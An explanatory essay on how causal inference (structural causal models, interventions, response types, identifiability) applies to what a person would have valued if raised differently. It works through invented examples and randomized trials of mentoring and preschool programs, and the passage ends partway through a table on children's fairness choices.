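# What a person would have valued if raised differently: causal models of value formation and the limits of identification

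## What does it mean to ask what someone would have wanted if raised differently?

A counterfactual preference is the preference a person would have had under circumstances that never arose. Examples often involve upbringing, because people take many of their values from the families, schools and communities they grow up in. Some theories of welfare appeal to such preferences, as do some proposals for what AI systems should aim at. Causal inference, the branch of statistics and computer science that deals with cause and effect, provides a way to state exactly what a claim about such a preference means.

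Ana, an invented person, went to an ordinary school, where pupils worked for their own marks. As an adult, she does not put obligations to her community before her own career. Would she now put her community first if she had gone instead to a communal school, where pupils cook, clean and study in groups and answer to one another for the work? X is her schooling, with 0 for ordinary and 1 for communal. Y is the value, with 1 if she puts community first and 0 if she does not. We know that X = 0 and Y = 0 for Ana.

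Asking what Ana would have valued if raised differently means going back to her childhood, changing her school and leaving her adult values open. This is easy to confuse with reasoning about her actual past. Someone who knows Ana's values but has lost her school records might say, "If Ana did go to a communal school, she came out of it putting her career first." That is certainly true, because her values are known. But "If Ana had gone to a communal school, she would still put her career first" may well be false. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, explains the difference with a stock example from philosophy. Most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. We judge the first sentence by holding Kennedy's death fixed as a known fact, and the second by going back in history, changing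 what Oswald does and leaving open whether Kennedy dies.

That instruction is still vague without a causal model to specify what else about Ana's life changes along with the school.

### A model of schooling and values

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that give each variable's value from its causes and from unobserved background factors. In the formal definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use, a model has four parts: the background factors U, the variables V that the model explains, one function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution P(U) over the background factors. For Ana two equations are enough:

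X := f(U_X)

Y := g(X, U_Y)

The sign := marks an assignment, which means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side and not the reverse. Ordinary algebra has no such direction. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl illustrates this with a disease x and a symptom y. The equation y = βx + u can be rearranged into x = (y − u)/β, which a careless reader could take to mean that symptoms cause diseases. In the schooling model, Ana's school influences her adult values, not the other way around.

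The background factors are everything outside the model that makes one person differ from another. U_X covers whatever decided which school a child attended, such as the parents' income, address and views on education. U_Y covers whatever else shapes the value, such as genes, temperament or a serious illness at the age of nine. Pearl stresses that background factors are part of physical reality. The leftover term in a fitted regression line, by contrast, is a product of the analysis and is uncorrelated with the explanatory variables by definition. Background factors can also be correlated with one another. For example, parents with strong communal convictions may choose the communal school and also teach those convictions at home, which would make U_X and U_Y correlated.

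Each person in the population corresponds to one setting of the background factors, written u. Given u, the two equations determine one school and one value, so the model's only randomness, described by P(U), is in which person we look at. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) study nondeterministic models, in which chance remains even after every background factor is fixed, so the same child in the same school could still end up with different values. They prove that, without further assumptions, deterministic and nondeterministic models allow exactly the same joint distributions of schooling and of outcomes under each schooling, so we lose nothing for now by using the simpler deterministic version.

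When Ana changes schools, her genes stay the same, and so does her illness at nine, provided the school had nothing to do with it. Her school friends do not stay the same, because they are a consequence of her schooling, and the function g already includes any influence they have on her. Chance events also have to be classified as background factors or effects. The introductory essay *What is a counterfactual?* gives the example of a dice game, where working out how the game would have gone after a different move requires knowing whether the player would have got "the same" roll or a new one. In the model, the roll is either a background factor, which does not change, or an effect of the move, which may.

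### Changing the school

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the upbringing to x from outside. It replaces the equation X := f(U_X) with X := 1 or X := 0 and leaves every other mechanism, including the function g, and the distribution of background factors unchanged.

Setting a variable differs from observing it, as Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate with two dice. Let X be the sum of the dice and Y the difference between them. If we observe that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is 0. Now suppose that somebody reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. This intervention, written do(X = 2), doesn't affect the dice, so the reported sum gives no information about them and the probability that the difference is 0 is still 1/6.

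The do-operator also gives a meaning to "what Ana would have valued". A potential preference, Y_x, is the value a person would hold if given upbringing x. We find it for a person with background factors u by replacing the equation for X with X := x and solving for Y. Ana therefore has two potential preferences: Y_0, her value after ordinary schooling, and Y_1, her value after communal schooling. Since she had ordinary schooling, Y_0 is the value she actually holds, which is 0. Y_1 is what she would have valued if raised differently, and we cannot observe it. *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) describes the same problem in medicine, where no patient can both receive a treatment and go without it.

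In the structural account, the mechanisms determine what carries over from the actual world, and the only departure from them is the small change that sets X. Pearl contrasts this with the philosopher David Lewis's well-known approach, which evaluates a counterfactual by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours. Similarity between whole worlds is hard to judge.

### Three questions about schooling and values

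Questions about the effect of schooling come in three kinds, which people often run together.

A researcher could survey adults and compare those who went to communal schools with those who went to ordinary ones. Comparing P(Y = 1 | X = 1) with P(Y = 1 | X = 0) shows how values differ between people who actually grew up in these two ways. The difference might come from the schools or from the kinds of families that choose each one.

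An interventional question is about how values would be distributed in a population if everyone had the same upbringing, such as what share of people would put community first if everyone had communal schooling. This share is written P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), or equivalently P(Y_1 = 1). Researchers can estimate it with a randomized trial, because a lottery replaces f, so a child's school no longer depends on the child's family.

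An individual counterfactual asks what a person whose actual upbringing and values are known would have valued after another upbringing. For Ana it is

P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0).

The expression has a value after communal schooling to the left of the bar and facts about a person who never had that schooling to the right. Do-notation cannot express this, because P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1), Y = 0) would be the probability that someone holds the value given that the same person, in the same world, does not. Using separate symbols for the two potential preferences removes the contradiction. Watson and Beckers call this quantity by its standard name, the probability of sufficiency, and give the example of a non-smoker without cancer who wonders how likely cancer would have been had he smoked.

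These are the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactuals, or seeing, doing and imagining. According to *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a model that is enough to answer counterfactual questions is also enough to answer interventional and associational ones, but the reverse does not hold. A shop's sales records show that customers who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss, but the records alone do not show what customers would do if the shop doubled its prices. Similarly, a drug trial does not show how the people who took the drug would have fared without it, since nobody can run the trial again on the same people.

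The answers can be very far apart even within one model. Bareinboim and colleagues work through a made-up disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance. Resistant patients always survive if they take a certain drug and usually survive without it. Patients without resistance always die if they take the drug and sometimes survive if they don't. Doctors mostly give the drug to people with a symptom that only resistant patients develop. The three levels then look like this:

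| Level | Question about the drug | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many survive among those who took it, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of those who went without it and died, how many would have survived with it? | About 2% |

A survey makes the drug look very effective, but giving it to everyone would be disastrous. Among patients who went without the drug and died, the share who would have survived with it is even lower than the survival rate under that policy, because nearly all of them lacked resistance. Their deaths are evidence of this. Among patients who went without the drug and lived, the share who would have survived with it is higher, about 11%. Both groups went untreated, so these shares differ only because the patients' actual outcomes differ.

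The same thing can happen with values. Suppose a trial assigns children to the two kinds of school by lottery and follows them into adulthood. Of those sent to communal schools, 60% grow up to put community first, compared with 40% of those sent to ordinary schools. Suppose also that Ana was sent to an ordinary school and grew up to put her career first. We can't assume she would have had a 60% chance of putting community first after communal schooling, because that figure applies to a child about whom nothing more is known. Ana's adult values are evidence about her temperament and other background factors, which she would have brought with her to the communal school.

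Because people usually hold values to some degree, a graded version of the trial is also useful. In this version, each adult gets a score for how far he or she puts community before career. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0.5 after communal schooling and 0 after ordinary schooling. (If a score above 0.25 counts as holding the value, these distributions reproduce the 60% and 40%, to the nearest percent.) Ana scores −1, which is lower than about 84% of the pupils who had ordinary schooling. About 93% of pupils score above −1 after communal schooling, but that figure again describes a population, whereas the individual counterfactual is the score Ana herself would have had with communal schooling.

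### Computing the answer when the equations are known

Someone who knew the functions and the distribution of background factors could answer Ana's question with a routine calculation. Pearl divides it into three steps. Abduction updates the probabilities of the background factors using the known facts. Action replaces the equation for X with the upbringing in question. Prediction recomputes Y from the changed model, using the updated probabilities.

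To illustrate the steps, suppose that only two traits matter, both present before a child starts school: whether the child is sociable and whether the child is contrary. Ordinary schools change children little, so sociable children grow up to put community first and unsociable ones don't. Communal schools urge every child to put community first, and all of them adopt the value except the contrary ones, who react against it. Suppose 30% of children are sociable and not contrary, 10% are sociable and contrary, 30% are unsociable and not contrary, and 30% are unsociable and contrary. These shares are invented, but they reproduce the trial's results. The 40% of children who are sociable hold the value after ordinary schooling, and the 60% who are not contrary hold it after communal schooling.

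*Abduction.* Ana had ordinary schooling and does not hold the value, so under the assumed equations she must have been an unsociable child. A lottery chose her school, so it adds no further information about her traits. Half of unsociable children are contrary, so the probability that Ana was contrary rises from 40% to 50%.

*Action.* Set X := 1, and leave Ana's traits as they are.

*Prediction.* In a communal school she comes to put community first unless she is contrary, so the probability that she would have done so is 50%.

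The result is lower than the trial's 60% because, in this imaginary population, the unsociable children are more often contrary than the sociable ones. If the two traits had been independent, Ana's actual values would not have changed the answer.

The 50% reflects our ignorance about which kind of unsociable child Ana was. It does not mean that she would have half-held the value or that chance would have decided it. If an old school report described her as a girl who did the opposite of whatever she was told, the probability would drop to zero. Every step of the calculation depends on the equations and on how common each trait is, and nobody knows either for real children.

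### Response types and identifiability

Real background factors are of course far more numerous than two traits. With two kinds of schooling and a value that people either hold or don't, however, all of them together can make only four differences that matter. A person's response type is his or her pattern of potential preferences:

| Response type | Y_0 (ordinary) | Y_1 (communal) | Share in the imaginary population |
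|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the value either way | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Holds it only with communal schooling | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| Holds it only without communal schooling | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Holds it neither way | 0 | 0 | 30% |

The classification comes from epidemiology. According to *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, Greenland and Robins described four types of response to an exposure in a 1986 work. The doomed fall ill whether exposed or not, and the immune stay well either way. The other two groups are susceptible people, and the exposure causes the disease in one group and prevents it in the other. Peña (2023), in *On the Probability of Immunity*, applies similar labels to treatment, calling patients "benefited" if they survive if and only if treated. Values have no obvious counterpart to sickness and health, so plain descriptions are safer here than these labels.

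Ana's actual value rules out the two response types with Y_0 = 1. Either she would have held the value only with communal schooling, or she would not have held it with or without communal schooling. The probability that she is the first type, P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), is that type's share of everyone in the two remaining groups, which is 30 out of 60 in the imaginary population.

The table also shows that an average effect may reveal little about individuals. In this population, communal schooling raises the share of people with the value by 20 percentage points because 30% of children gain the value from it and 10% lose it. Peña notes that a trial's average effect does not generally determine the share of any response type.

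Evidence can settle a question of this kind only if the answer is identifiable. Pearl defines a quantity as identifiable if any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and produce the same data also give the same value for that quantity. If two such models give different values, more data of the same sort will not help, because both models predict it equally well.

Bareinboim and colleagues construct such a pair for a treatment and recovery, and their example adapts easily to schools. Suppose a survey finds that half of all adults went to communal schools, and that half of the adults from each kind of school hold the value. In one model that fits these findings, two independent coin tosses determine which school a child attends and whether the child comes to hold the value. Schooling then has no effect on anybody, and if everyone went to a communal school, 50% would hold the value.

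In the rival model, half of all children come to hold the value whichever school they attend, a quarter never hold it, and the remaining quarter hold it only if they attend a communal school. Families never send this last group to one. Of the children who would hold the value anyway, half go to each kind of school, and all the children who would never hold it go to communal schools. The survey results are the same as before, with half the adults from each kind of school holding the value. But if everyone went to a communal school, 75% would hold it. The survey alone therefore does not identify the effect of communal schooling.

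An added assumption can change this. If the background factors behind a child's school are independent of those behind the child's values, the rival model drops out, and the interventional question has a single answer. The reason takes one line:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = P(g(1, U_Y) = 1 | X = 1) = P(g(1, U_Y) = 1) = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

The middle step can drop the condition X = 1 because the school a child attended is independent of U_Y. In a survey, researchers have to argue for this independence, and it is often doubtful. In a trial, the lottery guarantees it, so the figures of 60% and 40% are identifiable. Ana's individual counterfactual is still not identifiable, because the lottery lets us estimate how common each value is after each kind of schooling, but not which children would hold a given value after both.

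## How can an upbringing be represented as an intervention?

A single variable for ordinary or communal schooling leaves out most of what people mean by an upbringing. Children pass through a series of environments, and the values they already hold affect what the next environment does to them. A fuller model therefore divides a young person's life into periods. E_1 to E_T are the successive environments, such as the home in infancy, a primary school, a secondary school and a first job. V_t stands for the person's values at the end of period t:

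V_t := f(V_{t−1}, E_t, U_t)

The background factors U_t include genes and temperament, which matter in every period, and the chance events of period t. The adult value Y is now part of V_T.

The economist Fabien Petit proposes a simple form for the function f. In the model of Petit (2021), in *Individuals' values over the lifecycle*, people dislike departing from their own past values and also dislike differing from the group they identify with. They settle on a weighted average of the two. If both count equally, and we add a term for chance, the equation becomes

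V_t := ½V_{t−1} + ½G_t + U_t,

where G_t is the group's average value. Suppose a child starts at 0, communal pupils average 1, ordinary pupils average 0, and nothing happens by chance. A child who attends a communal school and then an ordinary one rises to ½ and falls back to ¼. With the schools in the opposite order, the child stays at 0 and then rises to ½. Both children spent one period in each kind of school, so a variable that merely counted communal years would treat their upbringings as identical.

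### The causes around a child

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Parents' genes have arrows to the child's genes and the parents' own values, which in turn have arrows to the home they provide and the school they choose. The school influences the child's friends and beliefs about how the world works, and both influence the child's values. The function f combines these routes. The child's genes influence temperament, which has arrows to the child's values, the child's friendships and the parents' behavior.

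Influence between parents and children therefore runs both ways. For example, *Values and Political Preferences in Childhood* (Johnston, Opertti and Keskintürk, 2026) cites research on immigrant families in which the children often teach their parents about politics. Dividing childhood into periods removes the loop that this seems to create. A mother's behaviour this year influences her son's values at the end of the year, and those influence her behaviour next year.

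### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose a researcher compares adults who had strict parents with adults who did not, and finds that the first group holds more authoritarian attitudes. Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, use a linear equation to show what such a comparison contains. Write Y = βT + U, where T is 1 for a strict upbringing and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of setting T from outside, and U is everything else that affects the attitude. The average difference between the two groups is then

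β + E(U | T = 1) − E(U | T = 0).

If strictness adds 0.2 to a person's score, and the children of strict parents would have scored 0.3 higher than other children anyway, the two groups will differ by 0.5.

Such a gap can arise because parents supply both the genes and the home. Behaviour geneticists call this passive gene–environment correlation. In *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) looked for it in 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, so a closer resemblance between identical twins points to genetic influence. Data from parents and other siblings help separate what parents pass on through genes from what they pass on through the home.

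Parents passed on right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for established conventions and collective security, through both genes and environment, and the two were correlated. For social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others, the researchers found no significant transmission through the home and no significant correlation between genes and environment. The bias in a simple comparison may therefore be large for one value and negligible for another. To get these estimates, the researchers had to assume that some influences were zero, because their model cannot estimate them all at once.

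Adoption removes the genetic link between parent and child, but adoptive parents still respond to the child they get. In *Evocative effects on the early caregiving environment of genetic factors*, a study of adopted children, the intellectual performance of birth mothers predicted how warm the adoptive mothers were when the children were six and seven. It did not predict warmth at four and a half, and data from birth fathers did not fully support the result. The association at the later ages probably arises through the child's own behaviour.

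This second process is called evocative gene–environment correlation. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, then children's genes are affecting how parents act. Avinun and Knafo's *Parenting as a Reaction Evoked by Children's Genotype* combined 32 twin studies that treated parenting as the outcome, and estimated that genetic differences between children account for 23% of the variation in parenting.

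Studies that measure genes directly can find much smaller effects. *Evocative effects of children's education‐associated genetics on maternal parenting* used a Norwegian cohort and scored each child on genetic variants associated with education. After the researchers controlled for both parents' scores, a child's score that was one standard deviation higher was associated with only 0.03 standard deviations more literacy-focused parenting from the mother, and it had no clear link with positive parenting. This is compatible with the twin estimate, because the score covers only part of children's genetic differences, and temperament may matter more to parents than an aptitude for school.

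Children's influence on their surroundings creates a further difficulty when an upbringing is divided into several periods. Ana's values at twelve are an effect of her primary school and a possible cause of her choice of secondary school. Comparing only people with the same values at twelve removes part of the primary school's effect, but ignoring those values confuses the secondary school's effect with existing differences between the children who go there and those who don't. James Robins developed methods for such sequences, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) mention them in their comparison of causal frameworks in *Causal Inference*. The methods still need data on whatever influences both the later environments and the outcome.

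### Which arrows an intervention removes

In the graph, an intervention removes the arrows into the variable it sets. When an upbringing spans several periods, we have to say how many of its environments we are setting. We might send Ana to a communal primary school and let her later environments depend on their usual causes, or we might set every school and workplace until she is an adult.

| Arrow | Set only the first school | Set every environment |
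|---|---|---|
| Parents' values → first school | Removed | Removed |
| Parents' values → later environments | Kept | Removed |
| Child's temperament and earlier values → later environments | Kept | Removed |
| Each environment → friends, beliefs and values | Kept | Kept |
| Genes → temperament | Kept | Kept |

An intervention that sets only the first school allows a child who hates it to leave at eleven, while one that sets every environment forces the child to stay. The second is easier to describe, but few real upbringings are like it, because parents and schools usually adjust to the child.

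Both interventions assume that the function f stays the same when someone else chooses the environment. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy and warn that it can fail. Parents who chose a communal school will probably praise it at dinner, whereas parents whose daughter got her place in a compulsory lottery may make fun of it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* similarly notes that mothers who choose to start breastfeeding may continue for longer, or do it differently, than mothers would if someone else had decided for them. So the intervention "Ana goes to a communal school" is incomplete unless it specifies whether her parents wanted her to go there.

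### One label, many upbringings

"A religious upbringing" is even less specific. It might mean grace before meals, weekly services, a convent school, or parents who volunteer at a soup kitchen. These could well produce different values. According to *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, earlier studies found that parents' visible religious acts predict belief better than a religious upbringing does.

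In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) write Y(a, k) for the outcome a person would have if treatment a came in version k. In their example, the treatment is surgery and k indicates which of three surgeons operates. If all versions would give a patient the same outcome, we can drop the k. The version may matter for one outcome but not for another. For example, two communal schools might do equally well at teaching pupils to cooperate but have very different effects on their religious beliefs.

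When versions matter, one solution is to name one, for instance by asking what Ana would have valued after ten years at a particular convent school. Another is to ask about the version she would have received, which VanderWeele and Hernan write as K(a). The potential preference Y_1 then means Y(1, K(1)), her value after whichever communal school she would have gone to. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean, but it requires a second unobserved fact, namely which school she would have attended. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) notes that even the starting date can count as part of the version, and the child who had communal schooling second instead of first shows why.

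Ignoring the versions can even reverse the sign of an effect. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studies variables that add up several different things, such as "years of schooling", which combines different institutions, curricula and classmates. It proves that the combined variable can appear harmful even if every component helps.

Suppose weekly religious services add 5 points to a child's devoutness score, while grace at meals and a religious summer camp add 1 point each. Suppose also that children with one practice all attend services, and children with two all have grace and camp. Those with one practice gain 5 points, and those with two gain 2. A second practice then seems to lower the score by 3 points, although no practice lowers anyone's score.

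A lottery would not prevent this, because the problem comes from adding different activities into one variable. Caetano and colleagues also analyzed real data on children's skills and the hours they spent on homework, music, sport and similar activities. At least 30 to 40% of the weight in some estimates came from comparisons in which total hours went up while hours on some activity went down. Without those comparisons, the estimated effects were about twice as large.

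Researchers disagree about how precisely one must specify a cause. Wang and colleagues give obesity as a classic example of an ill-defined treatment, because people become obese, or stop being obese, in many ways, and these may affect the heart differently. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* defends the opposing view that a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can say how to manipulate it. That may be enough to call religion a cause of people's values, but if the convent and the soup kitchen would have led Ana to different values, it doesn't tell us what she would have valued.

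### Friends and later choices

A different school would have given Ana different friends, who would have influenced her next choices. Should we let all of these friendships and choices change, or hold some of them fixed?

In Petit's model, the effect of a different schooling can depend heavily on whether we hold a person's later friends fixed. People in the model identify with the group whose average value is closer to their own previous value. Suppose one circle of friends averages −1 and another averages 1, so the boundary lies at 0. Ana leaves her ordinary school at −0.2, joins the first circle and drifts towards −1. A communal school would have left her at 0.1. If she can then choose her friends, she joins the second circle and drifts towards 1, and the schools' initial difference of 0.3 grows to nearly 2. If we hold her actual circle fixed, she drifts towards −1 and the difference fades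 to nothing.

Someone who asks what Ana would have valued if raised differently usually wants to know how her life would have gone, so we should let her friends and later choices change. Holding her friends fixed suits a narrower question, such as whether the lessons themselves had an effect. But at a communal school, Ana might never have met the friends she made at the ordinary one, so "the same friends" may have to mean friends with the same values. As we let more change, we may eventually doubt that the woman in the alternative history is still Ana.

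### Chance events in the other history

Wang and colleagues repeat a puzzle in which someone offers you $10,000 if you correctly predict a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. On average, guessing tails is no better than guessing heads, so the interventional effect of the guess is zero. But you know the coin landed tails, so guessing tails would have won you $10,000. That conclusion assumes the coin would have landed the same way whatever you guessed.

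A two-period version of Ana's life shows what happens without that assumption. Suppose communal schools make every pupil put community first by the age of eighteen, and ordinary schools make none do so. Everyone then goes to a university that assigns room-mates by lot:

| Room-mate | Share of students | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Inspiring | 40% | Puts community first from then on |
| Cynical | 40% | Puts career first from then on |
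| Quiet | 20% | Keeps the value held at eighteen |

After an ordinary school, only the 40% of students with an inspiring room-mate end up putting community first. After a communal school, those with a quiet room-mate do too, which brings the total to 60%. These figures match those in the imaginary trial of the two kinds of school.

Ana went to an ordinary school and puts her career first, so her room-mate was not inspiring. The probability that her room-mate was cynical is 40/60, or two thirds, and the probability that her room-mate was quiet is one third. If she had gone to a communal school and had the same room-mate, she would put community first only if that room-mate was quiet, so the probability that she would do so is 33%. If the university had drawn lots again, her actual room-mate would be no evidence about the new one, and the probability would be 60%. If Ana remembers that her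 room-mate was a cynic, the first probability falls to zero and the second is still 60%.

In the equations, keeping the event means using the same background factor U_2 in both histories, and redrawing it means drawing U_2 independently for each. The choice depends on whether the schooling would have affected the lottery. If the university matched students by a number fixed at birth, Ana would have the same room-mate in both histories. If it drew lots in the order in which applications arrived, and a communal school would have posted hers a day later, she could have been given a different room-mate. Many accidents in a life, such as whom one sits next to, are of this second kind. A trial of schools could not show which version is right, because both predict 60% and 40%.

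### Measuring the values that result

The model also needs a definition of Y. Behaviour, such as how much time people give to neighbours, is observable but depends on money and opportunity as well as values. An upbringing that led to a better-paid job might therefore change how a person spends the week without changing what the person cares about.

Surveys ask about values more directly, but on a rating scale a respondent can call everything very important, which hides the trade-offs. Johnston and colleagues avoided this by having 228 American children, nearly all aged ten to twelve, each make 15 choices between pairs of values, such as having an exciting life and following the rules. Their approach uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which places 19 values around a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

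The researchers then represented each child's priorities as an arrow x from the centre of the circle. Its direction shows which values come first for the child, and its length shows how strongly. The probability that a child chooses value A over value B is

F(x·a − x·b),

where a and b are the positions of the two values, and F turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The product x·a is large when the child's arrow is long and points towards A. Two coordinates are enough to describe the arrow. One runs from openness to change to conservation, meaning tradition, security and conformity. The other runs from self-transcendence, or concern for others, to self-enhancement, or concern for one's own power and success.

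Ranked priorities can also miss an effect of upbringing, since a school that made pupils care more about everything would leave the ranking unchanged. With only fifteen choices, the measure is also imprecise. The correlation between parents and their own children was 0.23 for conservation and 0.13 for self-enhancement, but both rose to about 0.5, with much uncertainty, after correction for measurement error.

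Error of this size matters for an individual counterfactual because the calculation begins by inferring Ana's background factors from the values she actually holds. If her score partly reflects a mistake she made in filling in the questionnaire, we may take that mistake for a feature of her temperament or a chance event in her life. Kandler and colleagues used only four questions for each attitude, so they also ran their analysis with a correction for measurement error. In the corrected analysis, influences that family members do not share accounted for only 14% of the differences in authoritarianism, compared with 37% of the differences in social dominance.

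Upbringing might also change how people understand the questions. When Kandler and colleagues compared age groups, the questions seemed to measure the same attitudes in each, but people of different ages with the same underlying attitude gave different answers on average. Different schools could have a similar effect. Communal schooling might give Ana a more demanding idea of what people owe their community, so she would rate herself lower even though she cared just as much.

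Finally, values influence one another. Petit used two British studies that followed people over many years, and found that conservation rose among parents whose first child was a girl rather than a boy, and among people who had had cancer. Self-transcendence then fell by about a third as much as conservation had risen. This is evidence of one value affecting another only if neither event changes concern for others directly, which is doubtful for cancer. In a second analysis, which allows an event to affect both values, more conservation again lowered self-transcendence, but more self-transcendence raised conservation. V_t is therefore better understood as a set of linked values than as a single number.

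Reducing a person's set of value scores to one number can hide a large change. Two people might both score 0.3 on conservation, while the first scores 0.4 on self-enhancement and the second scores −0.4. They value tradition equally, but the first wants to get ahead and the second wants to help others. If a different school would have given the first person the second person's values, a study that measured only conservation would report no effect.

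The result also depends on the age at which we measure values. By middle childhood, values already have the circular structure that Schwartz described, according to *Parental Values and Children's Resilience*, but their order of importance keeps changing. If Ana had gone to a communal school, she might have put community first at eighteen and her career first at forty, so a question about what she would have valued must specify an age as well as an upbringing.

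## What have experiments shown about upbringing and values?

No lottery can give a child a whole new childhood, but researchers have used lotteries to assign parts of one, such as a mentor or a preschool place, and have then measured what the children came to value. If Z is 1 for the children a lottery selects and 0 for the rest, such a trial estimates

E(Y | Z = 1) − E(Y | Z = 0),

the difference between the two groups' average values. Because chance alone selects the children, this difference is the average effect of being selected. The same comparison works within a subgroup, such as girls or the children of single parents, if the lottery has no influence on who belongs to it.

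The comparison can still mislead if different kinds of children drop out of the two groups, or if selected children influence unselected ones. It also depends on questionnaire answers and choices in games meaning the same thing in both groups.

### A year with a mentor

In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2018), Kosse, Deckers and colleagues studied a German program called Balu und Du, in which volunteer mentors, mostly university students, spend an afternoon a week with a child of primary-school age. They might cook, visit a zoo or just talk. The researchers recruited 590 interested families in Bonn and Cologne who had a low income, a single parent or no parent qualified for university. A lottery selected 212 of the children, who were nearly eight on average, and the other 378 were the control group. About 74% of the selected children got a mentor, and each pair spent about 92 hours together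 on average.

The outcome was prosociality, a combination of generosity, trust and consideration for others. Children divided tokens, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and a child they didn't know, and answered questions about trusting people. Their mothers rated how kind and helpful they were. After the program, the selected children scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group (p < 0.01, meaning that a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the program had no effect). Two years later the gap was 0.22 (p < 0.05). Children from better-off families scored 0.23 higher than the control group when the program ended. The program's effect was clearest for sharing, borderline for trust, and not significant for the mothers' ratings.

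These averages include the quarter of selected children who never got a mentor. If the offer alone made no difference, the whole effect must come from the children who did get a mentor, and Kosse and colleagues estimate that those children gained about 0.4 standard deviations on average.

The average gain was also 0.21 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation by which a child's mother was less prosocial. This is still an average over children with similar mothers, so some of them may have gained nothing.

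The mentors were much more prosocial than the mothers, and the researchers attribute about 40% of the effect to contact with a more prosocial adult. They attribute another 20% to the extra time children spent on conversation, games and similar activities. The lottery did not assign these two factors separately, so the percentages depend on further assumptions, including that both factors were independent of anything else the mentoring changed.

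About four years after the program ended, *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty* (Abeler, Falk and Kosse, 2021) tested whether it had also made the children more honest. Of the 590 children in the original lottery, 394 took part, at an average age of twelve and a half. Each child silently predicted the roll of a die, rolled it in private and reported whether the prediction was right. Reporting a correct prediction earned €2.50. Nobody could tell whether an individual child was lying, because the prediction was only in the child's head, but only about a sixth of predictions should have been right. In the control group, 64.7% of children claimed a correct prediction, compared with 53.5% of the children selected for the program (p = 0.029).

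We can estimate how many children lied by assuming that none denied a correct prediction. In the control group, 16.7% should have won honestly, which leaves 48.0% who claimed a win falsely. This means that 57.6% of the 83.3% who predicted wrongly lied. The same calculation gives 44.2% for the selected children.

A third of the children had dropped out by this time, but the losses were almost equal, with 67.0% of the selected group and 66.7% of the control group remaining. Abeler and colleagues calculated that even the most lopsided pattern of dropout would leave the effect between 10.9 and 11.4 percentage points. That calculation assumes that being selected did not make some families more likely to stay and others more likely to leave.

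Mentoring reduced lying most among children whose parents were less warm. The researchers measured warmth only after the mentoring, so this comparison is valid only if having a mentor did not change how parents behaved. They found no sign that it did. In the University of Oxford's *New research reveals mentoring improves children's honesty years later*, Abeler describes the benefit as greatest for children whose parents showed less warmth or trust. But the evidence on trust is weak, because the estimated difference in the 2021 paper was smaller than its standard error.

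### What an average can conceal

The fall in lying from 57.6% to 44.2% looks like a modest improvement, but it does not tell us how many children changed. Count a child as honest if he or she would admit to a wrong prediction. Each child then has one of four response types, and very different mixtures of them fit the results:

| Response type | Share if mentoring made nobody dishonest | Share if it changed as many children as possible |
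|---|---|---|
| Honest whether selected or not | 42.4% | 0% |
| Honest only if selected | 13.4% | 55.8% |
| Honest only if not selected | 0% | 42.4% |
| Dishonest whether selected or not | 44.2% | 1.8% |

In both columns, 42.4% of children are honest without selection and 55.8% are honest with it, which matches the trial. In the first column, the program changed about one child in seven. In the second, it changed nearly everyone, making three children dishonest for every four it made honest. The second column is hard to believe because of what we already think about mentors and children. The trial gives no evidence against it, and a larger trial wouldn't either.

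The prosociality scores are just as ambiguous. The average gain of 0.27 standard deviations could mean that every child gained 0.27, or that the program also reversed the children's ranking. If the control group's average is 0, a child who would have scored −1 without the program might score 1.27 with it, while a child who would have scored 1 might score −0.73. If scores are symmetrical around the average, both patterns produce the same distribution of scores in each group.

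### Preschool, parents and fairness

Programs can also change what children consider fair without making them more generous. *The Effect of Early Childhood Education on Social Preferences* (Cappelen, List and colleagues, 2019) followed up a trial in Chicago Heights, a low-income area of Illinois. A lottery gave some three- and four-year-olds a full-day preschool place for nine months a year. It gave other children's parents fortnightly classes on how to teach them at home, with payments of up to $7,000 a year for attendance, homework and the child's test results. A control group got neither. Families took part for one or two years.

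More than two years after the programs ended, 302 of the children, by then aged six to eight, made four decisions about sharing. In three of these, they divided stickers between two other children, so they had nothing to gain. Inequality in the table runs from 0 (an equal split) to 1 (one child gets everything).

| Decision | Control | Preschool | Parenting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality left when one child had won all the stickers by luck | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
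| Inequality left when one child had earned more stickers by doing better at a task | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Share who preferred six stickers for one child and one for the other to two each | 42% | 49% | 57% |

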